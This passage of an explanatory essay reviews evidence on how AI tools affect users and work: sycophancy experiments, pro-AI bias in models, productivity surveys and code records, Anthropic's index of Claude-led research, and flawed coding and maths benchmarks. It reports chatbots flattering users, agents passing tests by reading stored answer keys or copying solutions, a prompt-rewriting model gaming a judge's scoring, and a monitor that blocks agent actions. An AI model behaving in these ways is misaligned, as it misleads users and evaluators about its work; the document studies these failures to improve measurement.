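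In the experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw random examples of the real rule discovered it, nearly five times the share among users of an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's users still grew slightly more confident, on average, over three rounds. The chatbot's one-sided examples did more harm by keeping people from discovering the rule than by raising their confidence.

Flattery can affect how people judge their own conduct too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) asked people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On 7-point scales, those who used the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points, when people only read a response to an imagined conflict. These figures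 compare two kinds of response, so they don't show how much either kind changes people's judgments compared with using no chatbot.

Other experiments found less effect, or the opposite one. Naveed and Fain compared four chatbots in policy discussions: one that put accuracy first, an ordinary one and two instructed to flatter. People changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of conversations, and their average confidence rose by about 0.4 points out of 5. Neither measure differed significantly between the chatbots. Confidence fell in 14% of conversations with the accuracy-first chatbot and 4% with the ordinary one, but this result was uncertain after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 200 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

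An abstract quoted by Human Progress describes a larger experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered people and gave them more reasons for the choice they already leaned towards. On average, its advice still moved them away from that choice, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted.

These results may be compatible. Someone who strongly prefers one option has probably thought less about the others, so even advice that favours her side can tell her something new about them. If the chatbot leaves out the other side altogether, as the one that chose number sequences did, her confidence can only grow. A chatbot's warmth may therefore matter less than whether it mentions evidence against the user's view.

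### Opinions about AI itself

None of these experiments measured people's opinions of AI tools before and after they used one. If a biased assistant can change users' views of the death penalty, it may also change their views of the assistant, but this is untested. Daily experience might make users' opinions of a familiar tool harder to change than their opinions of fracking, but they also spend far more time with the tool than the participants spent on one essay.

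Jakesch's experiment comes fairly close, because its topic, social media, is also a technology. Yu and colleagues came closer. In their study of short tasks, people who had started with AI were afterwards less likely to agree that working alone was faster. But that is an opinion about speed, and a person can be wrong about speed without changing her idea of good work.

The inference also depends on whether ordinary chatbots favour AI without being told to. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 11 models. They first asked for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-up businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. Trabelsi and colleagues don't count this as bias, since nobody knows how often AI deserves a place. All their questions also asked for the best or most promising options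 at present, and other researchers have found that this wording makes models recommend AI more often.

They then compared the models' salary estimates with official American records for 2,004 jobs, half related to AI and half closely matched jobs that were not. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. When the researchers changed only the job title in the question, from the non-AI title to the AI one, the estimate rose by about 10%, although the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more in the records.

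That comparison may exaggerate the bias. The records give the prevailing wage, which is the going rate for an occupation in an area, and employers can pay more. If AI specialists often earn more than the going rate, the models' higher estimates are partly right.

The third experiment avoids this difficulty by using the number of degrees and other qualifications that American institutions awarded. Relative to the true numbers, the models' estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. Some of this gap may exist because many AI programmes are new, since it fell to about 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year. Still, all 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments.

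There is fairly good evidence that models overrate AI as a field, but a model that overestimates AI salaries won't necessarily tell the writer to choose a chatbot over a human editor. Trabelsi and colleagues cite Jessica Bo and colleagues, who found that models' preferences between algorithms and human experts were inconsistent. Trabelsi and colleagues don't test whether a model's bias towards AI changes what its users decide, and leave that to future research.

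## Surveys, work records and developers' own reports

If using a chatbot for a year has changed what a writer considers good work, her answers to a survey about the chatbot will reflect that change. Researchers still run such surveys because they are cheap and can cover tasks that nobody would agree to do without AI as part of an experiment.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

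Answers about speed and value can differ and both be right. Speed compares how long a person's tasks take with AI and how long they would have taken without it. Value is how much the results matter to the person, the team or its leadership. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI made no difference to the other 36 hours of a 40-hour week, her work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, so she is 3.9 times as fast.

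But without AI she would probably not have built the website. If the website is worth only two hours of her usual research, she has produced 38 hours' worth of value in 40 hours and would have done better without the tool. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI makes a valuable project possible. METR expects that speed usually overstates value, and suspects that many people think about speed even when surveyed about value.

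### Consistent answers can still be wrong

METR asked people about value in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked for a fraction of the value, intending this question to mirror the first, so that someone who answered "two months" should also answer "one half".

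The answers were moderately correlated, but answers to the first and third questions differed more than METR had expected. METR scored each respondent for signs of carelessness, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models in general. About two-thirds of respondents showed at least one of these signs, but METR removed only 10 of the 359.

These checks can catch careless answers but not a mistaken belief. A person who believes that AI has doubled her output will answer two months, two copies and one half. These answers agree because they all come from the same belief, whether or not it is right.

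Agreement with earlier self-reports has the same weakness. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, reported a 2-times gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-times gain by March 2027. METR notes that the first figure is close to the speedup that developers in its early-2025 trial believed they had. But AI had slowed those developers down, so the match does little to support the figure. It could still be right for the survey's respondents, who did a wider range of work.

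METR looked more closely at the seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than value. The other two supplied too little information to judge. METR warns that its own bias could easily have affected this review.

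The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

### Why METR's own staff reported less

METR offers four possible explanations for why its own employees reported the smallest gains:

- They know that people in its first trial overestimated their gains, so they have corrected their answers towards the truth.
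- They give that trial too much weight and have corrected too far.
- They do different work, on which AI helps less.
- They are less free to switch to the tasks where AI would add most value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' answers are probably too high. If the second is right, the answers from METR's staff are too low. Under the last two, METR's staff really do gain less, and everyone may be reporting accurately.

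Researchers could separate some of these explanations by telling a random half of a new group about the trial before asking everyone about their gains. If the informed half reported gains as low as METR's staff did, knowledge of the trial would be enough to explain the difference. But this would not show which half was closer to the truth, because that requires measuring the gains themselves.

To estimate how much people value their AI tools, METR asked what they would give up to keep them for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and METR checked only some of the estimates. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude model helped measure how much people valued another Claude product.

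This circularity probably did little harm, because the model estimated pay, not the usefulness of AI. If it overestimated pay by 11%, as the models tested by Trabelsi and colleagues did for AI jobs, the correct figure would be about 32%. METR has better reasons to call the evidence weak, namely that some people said they would give up more than their whole estimated salary, and that it is mainly employers who benefit when employees produce more.

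### From lines of code to finished software

Work records don't depend on people's memory. Software developers leave unusually good ones, because websites such as GitHub store each change to a program with its date and author. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined these records with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They estimated the effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

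| What the record counts | Level after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. Suppose a release takes 50 hours to write and 50 hours to review and test. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the release takes 55 hours instead of 100, so the team can finish about 1.8 times as many releases in the same time. Even if the writing took no time, the team could only double its releases.

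Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. These apps may have been poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

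Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Anything else that changed between the two years could also affect the estimates, so they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

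The first row probably exaggerates the gain, because more lines do not necessarily make a better program. The last row may understate it, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a small repair. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data omit most software that companies build for internal use.

Respondents to METR's survey reported working three times as fast, which is close to the increase in commits. The gain in value they reported is closer to the increases in projects and releases, though mostly above them. This may be a coincidence, since the two studies covered different people. Or people who say they are three times as fast may be thinking of how much code they produce.

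### One company that set out to double its output

Records from inside a company can cover work that never becomes public. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that the firm would double productivity within a year with the help of AI. The measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer. The company supplied records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

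The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer with her own past and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a 25% increase.

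By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and continued to rise with use. He and colleagues' main estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI raised output to 1.46 times its level without AI. Other reasonable methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the company did not randomly assign the tools and productive developers may use AI more simply because they do more work.

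A target also gives people a reason to raise the count without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into three, but He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the gains began when each developer adopted AI, not when the company announced the target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in the count. The larger changes are good evidence against splitting, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show the added code was useful.

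The count also did not reflect a change in how the company checked its work. By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%.

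In early 2025, a merged pull request usually meant that a colleague had looked at the change. By early 2026, it often meant that one AI tool had written the change and another had reviewed it, possibly missing the same kinds of errors. The company's measure of AI's success had therefore become partly circular, even though no one had redefined it.

He and colleagues looked for signs of harm after code was merged. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored changes with repairs than with new features. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and code that is slowly getting harder to maintain may not produce a noticeable fault for years.

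The records also omit much of the cost. Spending on Claude Code at the company studied rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, but pull request counts don't include that spending. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so other firms would probably benefit less.

### What developers report about themselves

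AI developers publish both kinds of evidence about their own work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. If Anthropic resembles the developers on GitHub, its finished work could have increased much less. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. METR notes that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which describe the models' abilities and risks, reported surveys of fewer than 20 people. A later card, for Claude Mythos, reported a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. When Anthropic cited a survey of model use in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

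Polling more people doesn't make their answers easier to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the preceding year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

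The two figures are compatible because one describes individuals' work and the other describes the progress of the company's models. A researcher could finish her own tasks 12 times as fast and still have to wait for a training run or a colleague's decision. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR nevertheless considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering them and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

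### How Anthropic measures the share that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads". The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of several measures meant to help the public track AI development. The index is not based on asking staff for their impressions. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved.

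At AL3, as Mint describes the scale, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AL4's share of the work rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records. This complicates the use of AI judges, because a Claude model has to estimate how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard methods for such measurements, Business Today reports.

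If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the February figure rules out constant leniency in the rating model as an explanation for the rise. A model that always placed 10% of lesser work at AL4 by mistake would have produced an index of roughly 10% or more in February.

Rating errors that grew with the use of AI could explain part of the increase. Suppose 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or AL4, and the rating model wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4. The true share of work that Claude led would then be about 19%, or 10% if the model misrated one in five. Such errors would also have inflated the February figure if there had been much AL3 work then, but the August tasks may have been closer to the boundary and so harder to classify. The records may also have changed. If agents now write more of the progress messages, a model that rates the work from those messages may miss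 what people contributed in conversation.

These error rates are invented, but Anthropic could measure the real ones by having researchers who know the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. Automatic usage logs would be a weaker check, because they can show that a session changed a file but not whether a person or a model had the idea for the change.

Even an accurate 26% would not show how much faster Claude makes the research. Claude might lead many small tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, like the academic's website. The share also depends on how people divide the work into tasks. If Claude leads ten one-hour tasks and a person leads one ten-hour task, Claude leads 91% of the tasks but half of the hours.

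Anthropic also reported with the index that an automatic monitor, which checks every action by its research and engineering agents, blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. The agents may rarely have tried anything harmful, or the monitor may have missed most of what they tried. Planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor blocks would help to distinguish between these explanations, as injected pulses did for the gravitational-wave detectors.

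Outsiders can test parts of the method. Because the scale comes from Epoch AI, they could have people and a Claude model use it to rate the same tasks from an open-source project's public records, then compare the ratings. This would show whether such a model tends to overrate AI's part in the work. But only someone with access to Anthropic could check whether it selected its own records fairly and whether the model interpreted them correctly.

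It is unclear which way Anthropic's interests would bias the figure. A high figure helps promote Claude to customers and investors as the company prepares to list its shares. It also supports the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down and makes closer regulation more likely.

### What insiders know

Insiders have evidence that outsiders cannot reconstruct. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 in depth and examined their Claude Code usage. An interviewer can ask someone why their account doesn't match the usage data, which neither METR's survey nor the GitHub records allow. Insiders can also find out which experiments failed and which code nobody used.

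They also see models before release. When METR included unreleased models in its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, the figure rose from the 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 times. Someone who relied only on published models would have had an incomplete and slightly outdated record.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. He is right, and outsiders who dismiss every company figure as self-interested discard some of the best evidence available. But he also says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and that it is hard to say exactly by how much, even with all the company's records available to him.

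## Blinded comparisons and other ways to get independent evidence

In a blinded comparison, people do the same work with and without AI, and raters judge the outputs but aren't told which used AI. This can show how the work would have gone without AI, which a company's records can't, but only for work that people are willing to do both ways.

Suppose a magazine wants to know whether a chatbot improves its writers' articles.

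1. The magazine states its claim, which is that editors prefer articles that writers revise with the chatbot to articles they revise alone. "AI improves our writing" would be too vague, because people could read almost any result as support for it.
2. It fixes the measure before anyone starts: the share of pairs in which an editor picks the chatbot article, the number of pairs, and the result that would count against the chatbot. People with an interest in the outcome then can't choose the most flattering measure later or change the standard halfway through.
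3. Each writer pairs up similar assignments, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the chatbot. This supplies the missing comparison with unaided work.
4. Someone outside the trial removes file histories, leftover chatbot phrases and differences in layout, and shuffles the order. The editors' hopes and prejudices about AI then have less to act on. This person has to leave the rest of the wording alone, because the wording is what the editors are judging.
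5. Editors who rarely use chatbots read the pairs without consulting one. This removes much of the shared error and lowers the risk that the tool has already altered the raters' taste.
6. The magazine plants known errors in some extra articles, to find out whether the editors notice them.
7. It analyses the results as planned and counts every pair, including those a writer would now like to withdraw.

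Skipping one step can spoil the others. If writers choose which assignments get the chatbot, they may choose the easy ones, and even blinded editors will then prefer the chatbot articles because the assignments were easier.

### Planting errors to test the raters

If the editors choose each kind of article equally often, the two kinds may be equally good, or the editors may be reading carelessly. To find out, the magazine could put one wrong date or false quotation into each of 40 extra articles and ask the editors to mark any mistakes they notice. An editor who finds 35 of the 40 mistakes is reading closely, but if she finds only 5, her choices are weak evidence that the two kinds of article are equally good.

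The magazine should put half of the errors into chatbot articles and half into unaided ones. If the editors catch 18 of 20 in the unaided articles but only 10 of 20 in the chatbot articles, smooth prose may be hiding mistakes from them, and their preference for the chatbot articles deserves less trust. The main count should exclude these 40 articles because the magazine planted errors in them.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the opposite kind of planted test case, one that a system can pass only by cheating. He ran AI agents on contract analysis and code review, and some of them got perfect scores by reading stored answer keys, though their true pass rate was 68%. With an impossible case in the set, a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Human raters can be checked in a similar way by giving them two identical articles and the option "no difference". A rater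 who regularly prefers one of them probably isn't reading.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

Suppose editors truly prefer the chatbot article in 60% of pairs, where a useless chatbot would get 50%. The magazine wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. It also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of pairs it needs is

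((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The trial requires 388 articles, or 194 pairs, and the chatbot has to win about 57% of the pairs before the magazine can call it better. If the true preference is only 55%, the trial requires about 780 pairs.

The writer who considered tossing a coin for her next 40 assignments would get 20 pairs of articles. With so few pairs, she would have an 80% chance of detecting the chatbot's effect only if editors preferred its articles in about 80% of them. If a trial this small found no difference, the chatbot could still have a modest effect.

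The pairs also have to be independent, because ten editors who read the same pair give ten opinions about only one pair. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with the same chatbot and warned some of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Another 251 people then made 1,999 choices about which of two pieces a human had written, choosing the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. If all 1,999 choices were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 4,000 trials. But the choices concerned only 41 pieces, so one or two writers with an unusually natural style could account for the gap.

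### When raters can tell which text is the AI's

Suppose the chatbot gives no advantage, but editors recognise its article in 30% of pairs and pick it in 80% of those because they admire the technology. In the other 70%, they split evenly. The chatbot then wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, or 59% of the pairs. With 194 pairs, the magazine would wrongly declare the chatbot better about seven times in ten.

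Asking the editors to guess the source can reveal the problem. They should guess only after making all their choices, because the question draws attention to origin. If they recognise the AI text in 30% of pairs and guess at random in the rest, they will be right in 65% of pairs instead of 50%. They will also have picked the chatbot article in about 64% of the pairs where they guessed right, compared with 50% of those where they guessed wrong.

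That pattern has another possible cause. An editor who can't recognise the chatbot's article may assume it is the better one, so her guesses follow her preferences. The magazine could distinguish the two causes by adding some pairs and telling the editors that one article, chosen at random, came from the chatbot. Any shift in preference towards the labelled article comes from the label, because the text is the same either way. Editors should also be able to say that they can't tell. Tabach's judges had to name one piece as human, even though both writers had used AI.

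If the editors favour recognised AI text 80% of the time, the share of correct guesses shows how far recognition could inflate the result.

| Correct guesses about the source | Pairs in which raters recognise the AI text | Score of a chatbot with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 51% |
| 55% | 10% | 53% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 65% | 30% | 59% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |

In most studies, readers fall near the top of this table. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. These tests mostly showed one text at a time, and recognition may be easier when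 two texts are shown side by side.

People who use language models for writing every day are an exception. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that they identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away. They are also the people whose taste a chatbot is most likely to have changed. Choosing editors who rarely use one therefore helps keep the comparison blind and the judgments independent. If the magazine also wants to know what its chatbot-using readers think, it should report their choices separately.

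Wrong beliefs about the source can bias a comparison as much as correct ones. The same paper cites a study of poetry in which readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. If readers favour poems they believe are human, and believe the smoother poems are the human ones, their bias will favour the AI.

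Raters who are paid per pair may also paste both articles into a chatbot and copy its answer, in which case the magazine is unknowingly paying for an AI judge. Detection software is a poor way to catch this. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a test of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged 18. After the experimenters used AI to improve the essays, the detectors rated them as more human. A magazine that screened its raters' written reasons this way might dismiss honest non-native speakers and keep raters who polish their text with a chatbot. Detectors also can't help when raters only click on the better article, because there is no text to screen.

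Supervision is more reliable, but it costs more. Harvard FAS reports that 30 mathematicians spent two days at a Harvard centre in June 2026 refereeing AI answers to ten research problems. The organisers of such an event can ban chatbots from the room because everyone is in one place.

### When people will not give up the tool

All this assumes that people will do half of the work without AI. METR's second trial lost part of its control group because many developers would not do this. METR has since listed other designs, each of which solves part of the problem.

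Someone who refuses to work without AI for half the month may agree to do so for two days at a high rate of pay. But a two-day trial is too short to show whether the tool erodes skills or produces code that is hard to maintain.

Giving everyone the same tasks prevents people from holding back the ones they dread doing without AI, and makes the results easier to compare. But set tasks are unfamiliar. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers most on the kinds of task they knew best, so an experiment with unfamiliar tasks could make the tool look more useful than it is in developers' daily work.

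Researchers can also assign the tool by person, so that each participant uses AI for all tasks or none. This removes the temptation to submit only certain tasks, but METR expects that more of the people who most want to use AI would decline to take part. The design also has less statistical power. If developers' average times per task have a standard deviation of half the overall average, detecting a 20% saving takes about 98 developers in each group, however many tasks each completes. METR's second trial had 57 developers in total.

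Staggered introduction doesn't require anyone to give up a tool they already have, which people may resist more than waiting for a new one. A company with 80 employees could draw lots and give a new tool to 20 more of them each month. In the first month it compares 20 people with 60, and by the fourth month everyone has the tool. If the software firm that set out to double its output had done this, researchers would not have had to work out whether productive developers simply adopted AI more. But the comparison ends when the last group starts, so it can't measure effects that take a year to appear. It also fails if people who are waiting use the tool on a private account.

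### Checks that need no AI verdict

Some work can be assessed without a rater. A program can test whether another program gives the right output, and a load test can show whether a bridge holds. A year of chatbot use could change a human rater's taste, but it doesn't affect these checks, which also aren't trained on the same text as the model. But people design the checks, and can design them badly.

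SWE-bench is a widely used test of programming ability, built from real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. The model reads a report and changes the project's code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept the 500 that seemed sound for a version called SWE-bench Verified.

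OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests were too narrow. For example, one problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for more than the bug report described. One report covered a single mathematical bug but came with tests for three, and models that fixed the reported bug failed on the other two.

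The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. It didn't cover 362 of the problems, so the real share may be higher. It was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers, because such tests make a problem easy to pass and the audit looked only at problems the model often failed.

Many models had also seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code that developers use to train models, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI used another of its models, GPT-5, to question three models from different companies, and each could recite parts of some problems or their solutions. Another model judged how serious each case was. The circularity of using models to assess models matters little here because anyone can compare a recited solution with the published one, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the worst examples by hand.

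OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they could read the AI's analysis, and they found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

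The second review sensibly reversed the order used by the writer, who read her chatbot's reasons first. But the engineers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, so their work can't show how many of the other 445 are broken. Checking a random sample of those would have given an estimate. For example, if 5 of 100 sampled tasks were broken, the audit would have missed about 22 in total.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If the 30% of its tasks that are broken were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 70%, so models must have passed at least a third of them. Some of these tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Copying is another cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from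 the projects' histories.

OpenAI sells models that these tests grade, so it benefits if people blame the models' failures on the test. But it produced the first test and recommended the second, so both audits embarrassed it. Its examples from SWE-bench Verified are specific enough for outsiders to check.

Proof checkers have a similar weakness, because they don't check whether the statement being proved is the one the mathematician meant. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify step by step. If someone translates a hard conjecture into Lean and forgets to exclude zero, the result may be trivial to prove. For a set of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 statements from an existing Google collection and had AI translate the other 18. They passed a first review, but Epoch warns that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

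Mechanical checking also limits what people can test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says its collection of unsolved problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify. That spares people from reading every AI proof, but it leaves out problems whose solution is a new explanation or theory. Physical outcomes are often slow to appear and have many causes. An article's sales are independent of anyone's opinion of chatbots, but the cover, the season and that week's news all affect them.

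The software around a check can fail as well. Wahi had one model rewrite the instructions that a second model, the judge, used to score code, and a program kept whichever version came closest to a set of reference scores. In one run, the new version replaced all the instructions with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any scores, and the program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing score. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the program accepted the placeholder as an improvement.

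### How AI helped to correct FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. A program compares each model's answer with a stored one, so errors in the stored answers make the scores less accurate. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when they reviewed a random sample again, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, according to Epoch AI.

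AI then helped find many more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but held back new scores until people had thoroughly reviewed the problems. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

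This is a reasonable way to use AI to test AI, because the model's opinion didn't settle the matter. A mathematician can work through a flagged problem and confirm the error without trusting the model that found it. A false flag wastes some of her time. Epoch's list doesn't include the number of flags the reviewers rejected, which would have shown how reliable the AI's help was.

Errors that the AI shares with a problem's writer are a greater worry, because the AI won't flag them. Corrections could then favour models by fixing stored answers that differ from theirs and leaving wrong ones that match. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the update and that the ranking of models stayed similar. Unbiased corrections would also raise scores, because correct responses are marked wrong when the stored answer is wrong. To test whether the corrections favoured models,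 mathematicians would have to re-solve a random sample of the unflagged problems without AI.

Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This gives one of the companies being tested an advantage over the others, though it doesn't make the stored answers wrong.

### Authors who grade AI on their own research question

No program can determine whether research is good. The usual solution is blind peer review, in which referees assess a paper without knowing who wrote it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this works badly for AI-written papers. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI papers and announce only the accepted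 ones.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and extra money for computing. The answers weren't on the web, so the agents couldn't have seen them. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS.

The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help, which most colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data, gave up on them within hours, and wrote long papers about negative results. A second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

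The graders were not blinded. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and publish the reviews, along with the agents' work for one of the papers, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

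These biases probably didn't decide the result. A grader who dislikes AI might reject a borderline paper, but the criticisms here were specific, such as the objection to a sweeping conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which anyone can check. But two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at such work. If a later model writes a nearly acceptable paper, the grader's knowing that an AI wrote it will matter much more. Outside experts could then read the agent's paper and the authors' own without being told which is which.

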